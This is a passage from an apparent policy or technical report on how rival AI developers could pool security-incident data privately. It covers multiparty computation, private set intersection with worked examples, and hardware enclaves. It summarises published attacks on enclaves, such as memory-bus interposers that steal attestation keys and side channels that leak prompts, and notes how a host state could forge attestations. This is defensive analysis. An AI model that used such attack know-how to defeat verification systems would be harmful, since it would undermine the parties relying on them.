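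In the auction, as in the incident alert, neither side would let the other hold the data. Bogetoft and colleagues report that none of the three organisations wanted to be responsible for storing the bids, and that the method saved them a long negotiation over who could see what. Almost 80% of the farmers who answered a survey said it was important to keep their bids confidential. Danisco and the growers were satisfied enough to run the auction again.

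The system was less secure than rival governments would need. It relied on all three servers following the protocol, and any two of them could have combined their shares to read every bid. This level of security was reasonable for a sugar company and its suppliers, who did not suspect each other of sabotage.

### Pooling security failures with SCRAM

The closest precedent for the content of the alert is MIT's *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020), which presents a platform for companies to pool figures about their security failures and losses. The platform uses homomorphic encryption, so a central server can add up the figures without decrypting them. Every company must then use its own key to help decrypt the result.

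MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that seven large companies contributed data on 50 incidents. Three kinds of failure had each cost them more than $1 million in total: failing to stop malware, letting traffic through unauthorised network ports, and managing security logs badly. Every company said it blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through them caused many of the most expensive losses, a pattern no company could have seen in its own records.

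A later run covered 25 American firms from one sector. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, reports that over two and a half years the firms had only four incidents with losses above $5,000, which cost $580,000 in total. The researchers never saw the data, so they could not clean it and relied on an automatic check before each upload. In the earlier run, one firm had entered its data in the wrong format.

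The results also revealed more than the firms might have expected. The platform published the total and the number of losses in each price band. To fit their risk model, Reynolds and colleagues used these figures to estimate that the largest loss was about $450,000. Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, showed more generally that the published totals can expose individual firms, and that adding random noise, the standard remedy, works badly in small groups. It proposed two alternatives, one of which turns each figure into yes-or-no questions and randomly makes some of the answers false.

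Five developers are a much smaller group than 25 firms, which is another reason to publish only the one-word answer. False answers would protect the developers further, but an alert with a threshold of 12 could then go off by mistake at 11 or fail to go off at 14.

### Encrypted analysis over MISP

SCRAM's first users typed in their figures on computers disconnected from any network, which would be too slow for an alert. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that connects encrypted computation directly to MISP, an open platform that many organisations use to record and share cyber threats. Each organisation keeps its records in its own copy of MISP. A program on site fetches the relevant records, encrypts them under a key that all the organisations created jointly, and exchanges only encrypted totals with the other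 sites.

The design keeps each organisation's data secret even if all the others collude, as long as they follow the protocol. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues tried it on three tasks. The first, counting incidents by type of malware, is almost exactly the calculation the five developers need. On invented data, encryption added a negligible delay compared with the time the databases took to respond.

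The second task was to predict how serious a threat was, using about a million records from a public MISP feed. The model was right 96% of the time, and encryption did not reduce its accuracy. However, the model relied heavily on details such as whether an analyst had finished examining the event, so its predictions partly repeated judgments people had already made. The third task was to recognise attacks that flood a website with traffic, again using public data.

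These were tests rather than a service that rivals depended on, but they suggest a practical way to get counts into the system. The developers could agree on a common format and list of categories, and software could take the figures from records their security teams already keep.

### Who runs the servers

The five developers can use fewer than five servers. De Viti and colleagues recommend the smallest group of servers that provides enough protection, because delays grow quickly as servers are added and the common software works best with two or three. *ORQ*, for example, runs on two or three servers if they are semi-honest, and on four if one may be malicious.

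The servers must belong to organisations that are unlikely to collude, and they must also be under separate physical control. Liu and colleagues warn that if all of them run in one cloud company's data centre, a dishonest employee there could read every server's memory, so the parties would be no safer than if they had given the company their data.

The most natural choice for two blocs is one server each, perhaps with a neutral third. The builder then has to decide how many servers must take part in each computation.

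| Servers | How many must stay online | Who could read the counts by colluding |
|---|---|---|
| One per bloc | Both | The two blocs together |
| One per bloc and one neutral, all needed | All three | All three together |
| One per bloc and one neutral, any two enough | Two | Any two, including one bloc and the neutral server |

The two-server version protects the developers better than it might seem, because A's government would need the other government's share to read A's count, and the two seem unlikely to cooperate to spy on their own companies. But either government can stop the alert by unplugging its server.

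A server could easily go offline in a crisis, either because of the incident the alert is meant to report or because a government orders it to. If any two of three servers are enough, the remaining two can finish the run, provided the counts have arrived and the triples are ready. The drawback, as with the honest-majority protocols, is that the two servers that can finish the run can also read every count.

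For rival governments, it seems better to require every server to take part and accept that some runs will fail. Developers would be reluctant to enter honest figures if a single neutral operator could hand those figures to the other side. A failed run is also a kind of warning, and the rules could require the governments to telephone each other whenever one occurs.

The builder also has to plan for a server that deliberately sends bad data every week. The tags will stop each run but may not show who was responsible. De Viti and colleagues describe protocols with "identifiable abort", which expose at least one cheater whenever a run is stopped. These are worth the extra overhead here because otherwise each government could blame the other for the missing alert.

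## Finding shared indicators with private set intersection

The weekly count shows how many incidents the five developers had, but not whether one attacker caused several of them. To find out, the developers can use private set intersection to compare their lists of indicators without revealing the entries that don't match.

### Why exchanging hashes fails

As a shortcut, each developer could hash every entry on its list and send the hashes to the others. C and D would immediately see which addresses they share.

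However, D could uncover the rest of C's addresses by guessing, as a rival could with a hashed weekly count. An internet address in the common IPv4 format is a 32-bit number, so only about 4.3 billion exist. A modern graphics card computes billions of simple hashes a second, so D could hash every address and recover C's whole list within seconds. In 2017 a programmer called wITTus posted *Concurrent search of MD5-hashed IP through the entire IPv4 space in Rust*, a short program that splits the search into eight parallel parts on an ordinary processor.

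The usual ways of strengthening a hash don't solve this. The developers could add the same random text to every entry before hashing, but D has to know that text to compare lists, so D can add it to its guesses too. A deliberately slow hash function would lengthen the guessing from seconds to hours, but it would also slow down honest users. A secret key would keep outsiders from guessing, but C and D would both need the key and could still use it to guess the entries on each other's lists. They need a keyed hash whose full key neither of them knows.

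### Diffie-Hellman intersection

A long-established method does this with the mathematics of the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key. A small example uses the squares modulo 23, which are the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by 23. Apart from 0, there are eleven: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18.

Suppose C and D each have three addresses, and a public hash function maps each address to one of these squares. C's addresses map to 4, 9 and 13, and D's map to 9, 6 and 8. They share the address that maps to 9, but neither knows this yet.

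1. C secretly picks the exponent 3, and D secretly picks 7.
2. C raises its numbers to the power 3 and sends D the results: 18, 16 and 12. D raises its own to the power 7 and sends C 4, 3 and 12.
3. Each raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power and returns them in the same order.
4. Both look for numbers that appear on both of the final lists.

| Owner | Hashed address | After the owner's exponent | After both exponents |
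|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 16 | **18** |
| C | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| D | 9 | 4 | **18** |
| D | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 12 | 3 |

The number 18 is on both final lists and is second on C's, so C knows that its second address is also on D's list. The method works because the order of the exponents makes no difference, so (9³)⁷ equals (9⁷)³. The number 12 appears on both lists after step 2, but this is a coincidence, because C and D had used different exponents.

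D can still hash every IPv4 address, but to check a hash against C's list, it would have to raise the hash to C's secret power. In this tiny example, D could try all ten possible exponents. Real systems use sets of numbers so large that no ordinary computer could feasibly find the exponent. A large quantum computer could, which matters if a government stores the messages for years.

If each side shuffles the numbers before returning them, both learn only how many addresses they share. Two wary developers could start with this count and identify the matches only if there are enough to be worth discussing.

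### Oblivious pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn an input into an output that looks random to anyone without the key. It is oblivious if one party holds the key and another supplies the input and gets the output, without the first learning the input or the second learning the key.

Suppose D holds the key, 7, and C wants the result for its address, which hashes to 9. C picks a random number, 4, and sends D 9⁴, which is 6. D raises this to the power 7 and returns 3. C then removes its mask by raising 3 to the power 3, because multiplying an exponent by 4 and then by 3 has no effect when there are eleven squares. The result is 4, the same as 9⁷, computed without C seeing the 7 or D seeing the 9. In practice, C then hashes this number together with the address.

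To find matches, D applies its key to its own list and sends C the results. C obtains results for its own entries and compares the two sets. C needs an answer from D for every guess, so D can limit the number of guesses. *Anonymous CTI Sharing* describes a prototype that adds this kind of intersection to OpenCTI, an open platform for threat data, so that two organisations can publish only the indicators they share.

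Several parties can also each hold part of the key. C sends the same masked number to each of them and multiplies their answers, which has the same effect as adding their exponents. With one key holder in each bloc, neither government would know the combined key.

### Reporting only what several developers hold

With five developers, requiring a match across all five lists could miss an attacker who targets only some of them. Comparing every pair of lists would reveal too much, because an address on two lists may just belong to a shared office network. The developers could instead set a threshold and reveal an indicator only if, for example, at least three of them hold it.

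They would also have to decide who learns of a match. Guan, van Assen and Erkin (2024), in *Collective Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection Protocols for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, distinguish three versions. In the first, one designated leader learns which of its own entries reach the threshold. In the second, every party learns this about its own entries. In the third, everyone learns every entry that reaches the threshold, so B could block an attacker's address before the attacker reached B. But the developers might not want the third version for a list of their own weaknesses, because a developer without a particular weakness would learn that others have it.

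Telling everyone also makes it easier for colluders to work out who holds an entry. In an example from Guan and colleagues, there are seven parties and the threshold is four. If three parties collude and see a match that is on none of their lists, they know that the other four all hold it. To prevent this, the threshold must be larger than the number of colluders, and the number of parties must be larger than the sum of the two. With five developers, no threshold meets both conditions if two or more collude. It therefore seems better for rival blocs to tell only the developers that hold the indicator, and let them decide whether to warn the rest.

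*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) describes a further variant that also lets the leader learn which parties hold each match. This would help a developer that urgently needs to know whom to call, but it would also expose who had been attacked.

### Finding attackers in Canadian network logs

In *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2026) tested a threshold protocol on real data from CANARIE, an internet provider for more than 700 Canadian research and educational institutions. Of these, 106 take part in CANARIE's intrusion-detection programme, which treats an outside address as malicious if it contacts a minimum number of institutions within a set period. According to earlier research cited in the paper, this simple rule catches 95% of attacks that target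 several institutions. That figure does not count false alarms, which could come from harmless projects that scan the whole internet.

The institutions now send CANARIE their logs in readable form. The logs contain far more than CANARIE needs for this rule, and privacy laws in Canada, the European Union and California treat internet addresses as personal data. Speed also matters, because an industry analysis cited by Arpaci and colleagues found that 75% of attacks on institutions spread to a second institution within a day, and over 40% within an hour.

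#### How the protocol recognises a match

The protocol uses Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number as the starting height of a curve and gives each party one point on it. With a threshold of three, any three points determine the curve, but someone with only two learns nothing about its starting height. The scheme is usually used to recover a secret number, but here the starting height is always zero, and the curve's shape depends on the address.

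Suppose A, C and D, numbered 1, 3 and 4, all hold the same address. From a secret key and the address, each calculates the same curve, say 20x + 7x² modulo 101. A's point is at height 27, C's at 22 and D's at 91. Each sends its height to a server called the aggregator, which checks whether the three points lie on a curve that starts at zero. For parties 1, 3 and 4, this means doubling A's number, subtracting twice C's and adding D's:

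2 × 27 − 2 × 22 + 91 = 101, which is 0 modulo 101.

If D held a different address and sent 50 instead, the result would be 60, which is not a match. With a modulus this small, unrelated numbers would produce a false match about one time in a hundred, so the real system uses a modulus of about 2.3 billion billion.

The aggregator doesn't know which of the institutions' numbers come from the same address. For 33 institutions with 144,000 addresses each, trying every possible set of three would take about 16 billion billion checks. Labelling each number with a keyed hash of its address would solve this, but it would also reveal how many addresses each pair of institutions shares, including addresses that fall below the threshold.

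Arpaci and colleagues instead have each institution place its numbers in large tables, using a keyed hash of the address to choose the position. Each position holds one number, so if two addresses map to the same position, a second keyed hash determines which number stays. Random numbers fill the empty positions. The aggregator compares only numbers in the same position, which cuts the work to about 47 billion checks. A single table could miss a match more than a third of the time, so each institution makes 20 tables with different arrangements, which reduces the chance of missing a given match to below one in a trillion.

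#### Who learns what

Each institution learns which of its own addresses reached the threshold, but not who else holds them. The aggregator learns which institutions share each match, but not the address. For rival AI developers, even knowing who shares a match could be sensitive, since it shows which of them have been attacked from the same address.

The protocol has two versions, which protect against different kinds of collusion. In the simpler one, all the institutions share a secret key and send their tables to the aggregator in a single step. This suits CANARIE, which the institutions already trust to some extent. But if any institution gave the aggregator the key, the aggregator could calculate the numbers for all 4.3 billion addresses and read every list.

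The other version replaces the shared key with oblivious functions and several key holders. It is safe as long as at least one key holder does not collude with the aggregator, and a participant can serve as the aggregator. It takes five rounds of messages, and participants need about ten times as long to prepare their numbers. This version, with a key holder in each bloc, is clearly better for the five developers. Both versions assume semi-honest participants.

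#### Running times and follow-up

Arpaci and colleagues used one week of logs from 54 institutions, recorded in November 2023, when the programme collected about 8 billion records a day. They kept only connections from outside addresses to inside ones, made a new list for each institution every hour, and set the threshold at three institutions. On average, 33 institutions took part each hour, and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses.

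On a server with 80 processor cores, the aggregator took 170 seconds on average to find the matches. The slowest hourly run took 438 seconds, with 40 institutions and lists of up to 220,011 addresses. These times exclude the institutions' preparation, which Arpaci and colleagues measured separately on artificial data. Preparation now takes longer than the matching. Still, they estimate that the best earlier protocol would have needed several days for the same job.

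With a list of 144,000 addresses and a threshold of three, the 20 tables hold about 8.6 million numbers, or roughly 70 megabytes per institution every hour.

After a match, institutions that hold the address would share it openly with the others and the aggregator through a platform such as MISP. They would then estimate how serious the threat was and take precautions based on the attacker's predicted next move. The protocol only identifies the few addresses worth discussing. Rival developers would still have to agree to discuss them, and D could see a match and say nothing.

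### Slower methods and shorter lists

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried two other designs, both of which reveal every match to every participant. For one, Guan and colleagues ran an existing protocol once for each party and then privately merged the results. On a laptop, this took 164 seconds for five parties with 128 addresses each, and about an hour and a half for nine parties with 1,024 addresses each. They concluded that the method was too slow for practical use, since threat databases often contain millions of entries.

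*Privacy Preserving Collaborative Attack Campaign Detection* (Vasanthakumari, 2026) moves most of the work to a cloud server. Each party puts its list into a Bloom filter, a row of bits in which hash functions choose several positions to switch on for each entry. A party looks up an address by checking whether all of its positions are on. This check never misses a listed address, but it can wrongly report an unlisted one as present, because other entries may have switched on the same positions. The parties encrypt their filters, and the server calculates which positions are on in enough of them. All parties must then help decrypt the result, so the lists stay secret even if the server colludes with all but one party.

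| Study | Computer | Parties and list length | Threshold | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arpaci and colleagues | 80-core server | 40 parties, up to 220,011 addresses | 3 | 438 seconds, excluding preparation |
| Guan and colleagues | Laptop | 9 parties, 1,024 addresses | 5 | About 5,500 seconds |
| Vasanthakumari | 8 cores of a larger machine | 10 parties, 100,000 addresses | 1 or 10 | Just under 2,000 seconds |

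Vasanthakumari's method is slowest when the threshold is about half the number of parties, because the server checks every possible group of that size. False matches are a greater concern, because a company that blocks every reported address could shut out real customers. The experiments looked up only addresses on at least one party's list, but real participants would not have the combined list. If five developers with a threshold of three looked up every IPv4 address, Vasanthakumari's chosen error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 430,000 false matches. Developers could avoid most of these by looking up only their own entries, but then B would get no warning about an address it had never seen.

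Speed should matter less to AI developers than to network operators. *Practical Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* cites a report that a central platform shared only about 4,000 indicators in half a year. If the five developers compare a few hundred confirmed indicators once a week, even the laptop method would finish within minutes.

### What the MISP team chose instead

The team behind MISP has explored private matching since 2017. In *Sharing Information and Intelligence without Disclosing It*, team members Dulaunoy and Huynen describe multiparty computation as resource-intensive and complex, and point out that participants usually have to be online.

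The Dutch research organisation TNO developed MISP's *SACTI* (2022), in which members use secret shares to count how often they have collectively seen each indicator on a published list. The system publishes an indicator's total only if enough members have seen it, because otherwise the figure could expose a single victim. TNO considers it fast enough for 100 members and 10,000 indicators, but tested it only in a simulation on one machine.

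Dulaunoy and Huynen turned to a simpler tool, a Bloom filter that one organisation creates and others can download and search offline. This works well for entries that are hard to guess. The format's documentation, hashlookup's *private search set*, gives the example of a list of Tor websites, whose addresses are long and random.

For IPv4 addresses, a downloadable filter has almost the same weakness as plain hashes, because anyone can test all 4.3 billion. With the example's settings of 10,000 entries and one false match per 1,000 lookups, testing them all would produce about 4.3 million false matches alongside the real ones. The false matches partly hide the real entries, but someone who already suspects a particular address could check it fairly reliably. Rival developers would be better off with an interactive protocol, despite the extra work.

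### Fishing, list sizes and repeated runs

Arpaci and colleagues note that private set intersection cannot prevent false inputs either. A participant can therefore enter an address it has never seen to find out whether others are watching that address. A government running a hacking operation could do this to check whether a rival's developer had noticed the operation.

A threshold makes it harder for one developer to fish for others' entries, but it does not stop several developers working together. If the threshold is four and A, B and C all enter the same invented entry, they learn from a match that at least one of D and E holds it. Only a threshold of five would prevent this, and they would then learn from a match that both D and E hold the entry.

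The developers could limit the length of each list. With a limit of 10,000 entries a week, trying every IPv4 address would take more than 8,000 years. However, a government checking one address needs only one entry. Requiring proof that every entry is genuine would be a stronger defence.

List lengths can also reveal information. In the protocol that Arpaci and colleagues designed, participants tell each other how many entries they have, and the longest list sets the size of the tables. A sudden jump from 50 entries to 5,000 would suggest that a developer was under attack. The easiest remedy is for everyone to pad their lists with random entries to an agreed length, such as 10,000. This takes more computing time, but not much at this scale.

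Most protocols are designed for lists that never change and must start again after every update, as Alborch, Chauvier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Updatable private set intersection and beyond*. These repeated runs can leak information. If C kept the same exponent every week in the Diffie-Hellman example, its shared address would always appear as 16, and D could tell C's old entries from its new ones. C should therefore choose a new exponent for each run. Arpaci and colleagues similarly include a run number in the keyed hashes.

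New keys don't hide changes in the results. If an address becomes a match on Tuesday and only E has updated its list since Monday, the others can conclude that E added it. This would be harder to work out if the runs were weekly and everyone updated at once.

### Near matches

All these protocols find only exact matches. If C records a website as "Example.com" and D records it as "example.com", the two entries have different hashes and the protocol misses the match. The developers therefore need common rules for writing each kind of entry. The format documented by hashlookup includes a field for such rules, and its example converts all text to lower case.

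Formatting rules don't help when an attacker slightly alters a malicious program to give it a new hash. MISP can also link files by ssdeep, a fingerprint that stays similar when two files share much of their content. But comparing ssdeep fingerprints privately means measuring their similarity rather than testing for equality, so the developers would need a general multiparty computation for each pair of files.

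### Matching AI incidents

The indicators in these studies come from ordinary cybersecurity, where defenders have long recorded them. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), an internet engineering guide, stresses that defenders must be able to detect indicators in the protocols and tools they use. They can detect some evidence from AI incidents this way, but often not the parts specific to AI.

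| Evidence | What developers could compare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious program | Hash of the file | A small change produces a new hash |
| Attacker's connection | Internet address | Attackers switch addresses, and innocent people may share them |
| Suspicious customer | Email address, phone number or payment details | One person can open accounts under different details |
| Jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards | No standard identifier | The same trick works in many different wordings |
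| Pattern of model behaviour | No standard identifier | Each developer describes it differently |

Private set intersection could therefore catch a banned user who moves from A to D with the same phone number, or a malicious file that turns up at three companies. It would probably miss two people using the same jailbreak in different words, because hashing the full prompt would find only exact copies.

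The developers could create a numbered catalogue of jailbreak techniques and model behaviours, and have their analysts assign a code to each incident. But if the categories are broad, almost every developer will report the same ones every week. If they are narrow, two analysts may assign different codes to the same event. A new technique has no code, and to get one, its discoverer would have to describe to the other developers the method it wanted to keep secret.

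With a short catalogue, a developer could also easily claim to have seen all 500 codes and learn which ones the others had reported. A better design would treat the codes as public and use secret shares to count the reports of each one, as SACTI does for known indicators. Everyone would then get the same totals, so a developer would gain much less by claiming every code.

The five developers could also convert each prompt into a list of numbers that captures its meaning and privately measure how close two lists are. They would all need to use the same conversion program and agree on how close two lists must be to count as a match. A loose limit would link harmless prompts to dangerous ones, while a strict limit would miss reworded attacks.

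The threshold should also depend on how distinctive the evidence is. Vasanthakumari suggests a low threshold for distinctive signs, such as the code of a known attack, and a higher one for common signs, such as network scanning. For the five developers, the hash of a rare malicious file might need to appear on only two lists, while an internet address might need to appear on three.

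## Running the computation inside a hardware enclave

Multiparty computation and private set intersection suit sums, comparisons and exact matches, but they are awkward for less structured tasks, such as deciding whether two differently worded prompts use the same jailbreak. An enclave can run almost any program at close to normal speed because it works on unencrypted data inside the chip. But the developers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever hosts the machine.

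Chip makers sell enclaves under the name "confidential computing". The current server versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others. Normally the hardware owner's control software can read everything in a virtual machine. With an enclave, the chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory under a key that this software never gets. The chip also detects attempts by that software to change the data or swap in an old copy (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

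### One session from start to finish

Suppose the five developers use an AMD server in the first country for the weekly alert. A session would run like this:

1. The developers turn the trusted party's six instructions into a program. Each developer reviews it, which is a large task in itself, and calculates the hash that the finished version should have.
2. The host, the company with the machine in its building, loads the program. Before the program starts, a small security processor on the chip hashes what the host has loaded. The result is called the measurement.
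3. The program creates a public and a private key for this session. Each developer sends it a new random number. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement, a fingerprint of the public key and the developer's random number. This report is the attestation.
4. Each developer checks that the signature traces back to AMD, that the random number is its own, and that the measurement matches the hash from step 1.
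5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts its count with the program's public key and sends it. A developer with a large file could upload it in encrypted form beforehand and now send only the key.
6. The program adds 3, 0, 5, 2 and 4, sends each developer an encrypted "alert" and erases the counts.

If the host loads an altered program that keeps a copy of the counts, the measurement changes and the developers send nothing. If the host restarts the correct program to ask a second question, the new session has new keys, which can't decrypt the old messages. This enforces the rule of one run a week, provided honest developers send their counts only once.

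*Proof of Cloud* (2025), by Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, describes an extra link in Intel's attestation. One Intel-made enclave on the machine signs the report, and a second uses a key unique to that chip to certify the first enclave's key. Intel certifies the chip's key. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, anyone can verify the report and decide which checks to make, so D and E would not need a checking service in the other country.

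### Whom the developers must trust

| Step | Whom the developers must trust |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on the program | Their own reviewers, to find any flaw or hidden function |
| Measuring the program | The chip maker, to have built the circuits and security software correctly |
| Signing the attestation | The chip maker, to certify only genuine chips, and the host, not to extract the signing key |
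| Releasing the data | Whoever wrote the software that checks the attestation |
| Computing the answer | The chip maker and the host, not to open a way into the chip or its memory |
| Delivering the answer | The host, to keep the machine running and pass on the messages |

Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. If a program has a back door that the reviewers missed, its measurement will still match.

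Asad and colleagues point out that the cloud company hosting the enclave usually owns the building and also runs the software on the machine. The design assumes that the company's software may be hostile but that its staff will not attack the hardware.

Enclaves also cannot guarantee an answer, because the host can switch off the machine. In the weekly alert, the host could pass the encrypted answers to A, B and C first. If their government learned that the answer was "alert", it could tell the host to block the messages to D and E. An enclave in one bloc's building therefore has the same fairness problem that Cleve found in protocols without a trusted party, and the host's bloc always has the advantage.

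### Speed and size on current chips

Adding five counts takes an enclave almost no time. Speed matters for heavier work, such as running a language model over incident reports, which requires GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. A GPU enclave can now cover all eight GPUs in a server, though older descriptions mention only a single chip.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. With well-configured software, protection slowed a model with 229 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training) by about 1.5% on four chips and 3% on eight. With common software as shipped, the slowdown was 30 to 40%, mainly because the GPU had to wait for encrypted transfers. Protection usually slowed training on eight chips by 10 to 13%, but by 24% with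 one compact number format.

Calculations take hardly any longer inside the enclave. The delay comes from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs. Each command to a GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer, so good software bundles many commands together.

A program that reads long reports and answers "alert" or "no alert" would be one of the less favourable cases, because models exchange much more encrypted data while reading a text than while writing an answer. In one test with inputs of about 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and answers of 256, protection reduced performance by 14.5%. The loss was 2% on inputs of that length for a different model that was divided among the chips in another way. Either loss would be acceptable for a program that runs once a week.

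Asad and Grunseid, who both work for the company Confidential.ai, assumed the enclave was secure and measured only its speed. They did not measure start-up, attestation or traffic between servers. Protected GPUs cannot use the usual direct connection to GPUs in another server, so a job that needs several servers would probably slow down more than they measured.

### The OpenMined pilot

In 2024, the AI company Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, tried using an enclave to combine assets that neither would show the other. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran the pilot. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the institute could test a company's model without seeing the model or revealing its test questions.

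GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Each organisation kept its own asset on its own server, together with a mock copy that the other could inspect. The enclave ran on a rented Microsoft machine with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

A researcher first wrote the test using the made-up copies. Both organisations then reviewed, approved and signed the code. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked the attestation. The two servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave only after this check. The enclave returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

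The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The rest was mostly people working out and approving what to run. The weekly alert would need this approval once, and again whenever someone changed the program. Governments would surely take longer than half an hour to give it.

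The pilot did not test whether the enclave could withstand an attack. It also left out large models and groups of connected machines, whose timing might leak information. The researcher could see the model's full design, which a company would normally want to hide. Participants found the technical details hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

Trask and colleagues wrote that nobody had to trust the cloud company hosting the enclave. Research published the following year showed that this claim was too optimistic.

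### Physical attacks for under $1,000

In 2025, researchers published three attacks called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail read the encrypted traffic passing through. Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so that two of them point to the same location.

All three exploit a shortcut in how server chips encrypt memory. The chips add no new randomness each time, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted block until the key changes. If the alert program stored each count in turn at one address, an observer who knew A's count could see whether C had entered the same number.

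In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this weakness to steal an Intel chip's attestation key. They controlled the machine's operating system, so they could place the data they wanted on the memory module they were watching. When Intel's enclave signs a report, it processes a secret number a few bits at a time and looks up each piece in a table. The interposer recorded the encrypted entries as the enclave wrote them, then showed which ones the enclave read back. These lookups revealed the secret number, and with it the signing key, from a single signature.

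Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts, and the assembly needed only tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

The attackers could use the stolen key to sign an attestation for any program on any computer. They also passed off another machine's NVIDIA attestation as their own while running the work with no protection. The chip they attacked had all its security updates, so a normal check would have found nothing wrong.

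In the case of the weekly alert, the first country's government could buy an Intel server, extract its key and run a fake enclave on an ordinary computer. D and E would see a valid attestation for the agreed program and send their counts, which the government could read. The government could also send them a false "no alert".

AMD's newest chips can hide even the encrypted data from the owner's software, but not from an interposer, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on these chips too.

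### Attacks that need only software

Some attacks do not require anyone to open the machine. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) showed that a host can infer what users type into a language model inside an Intel enclave. Before the model processes a prompt, a program on the main processor looks up each word or part of a word in a table. The host cannot read the table while it is in use, but it can observe which parts of memory the program accesses. Because the table's layout is public, these accesses reveal the words. Protecting the GPU does not prevent this leak, which happens before the GPU starts work.

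This is a side channel, an unintended signal that leaks secrets from a working device. Hornetz and colleagues found it on all three generations of Intel server chips they tested. They built a lookup method that accesses memory in the same way for every word, with an acceptable slowdown. The weekly count is easier to protect because a program can add five numbers using the same memory locations whatever the numbers are.

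*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan chips that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with this secret can forge attestation reports, so the developers should reject all attestations from Milan chips.

| Attack | Access needed | Chips | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical | Third-generation Intel Xeon | A dictionary for reading some encrypted data |
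| Battering RAM | Physical | Servers with older DDR4 memory, including third-generation Xeon | Secrets from enclave memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Newer Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD enclave |
| TDXRay | Software on the host | Three recent generations of Intel Xeon | Users' prompts, and an encryption key in a standard test |
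| Milan attack | Software only | AMD EPYC Milan | The secret behind the attestation keys |

These attacks are part of a longer record of weaknesses. Intel counted 55 found during 2024 in its own and AMD's enclaves and related security hardware, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

### Why Intel and AMD do not plan a fix

Both companies replied that their products were never meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no remedy, for the same reason. Intel's threat model, its list of the attacks a product should withstand, also excludes the kind of side channel that TDXRay uses.

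*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that repairing the memory encryption would take new hardware rather than a software update. An earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted these attacks by varying the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. It could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version was designed for a terabyte.

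The companies' position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. A large cloud company keeps its servers in locked buildings, and if customers caught it soldering wires to those servers, it would lose far more in business than it could gain from the tampering. Rezabek and colleagues rely on this argument when they treat the data centre as a trustworthy third party.

It does not work when the host answers to a rival state. A government can order a company to open a server and keep quiet about it, and can protect the company from the consequences. It can also spend much more than $1,000 on an attack and use methods such as opening the chip package or disturbing the chip's voltage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that existing AI chips could resist a well-funded state, and the attacks published since then give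 more reason for doubt.

### Guarding the machine together

The most direct remedy is to keep the machine where neither bloc can reach it alone. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that two rival blocs guard together. In their design, the inspecting side supplies and operates the computers. The side with secrets controls the outer room, searches people as they leave, limits data connections and blocks radio signals.

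The alert needs a different division of labour, because both blocs have secrets in the machine and both have to believe its answer. Each would want its own guards at the door and its own lock on the cabinet. A single server is much easier to guard than the centres Scher and Thiergart have in mind when they call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", since those centres must be able to repeat parts of large AI training runs. The server could stand in a neutral country, but guards from both blocs would still have to watch it, because the neutral government could attack it too.

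Guards will not notice everything, so seals and cameras should record any attempt to open the case. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for international agreements should aim for reliable evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because no device is completely tamper-proof. Evidence of tampering protects secrets less well than nuclear material, because finding a broken seal cannot undo a leak. Inspectors from both blocs should therefore check the seals shortly before each weekly run, and the developers should send nothing until both sides approve.

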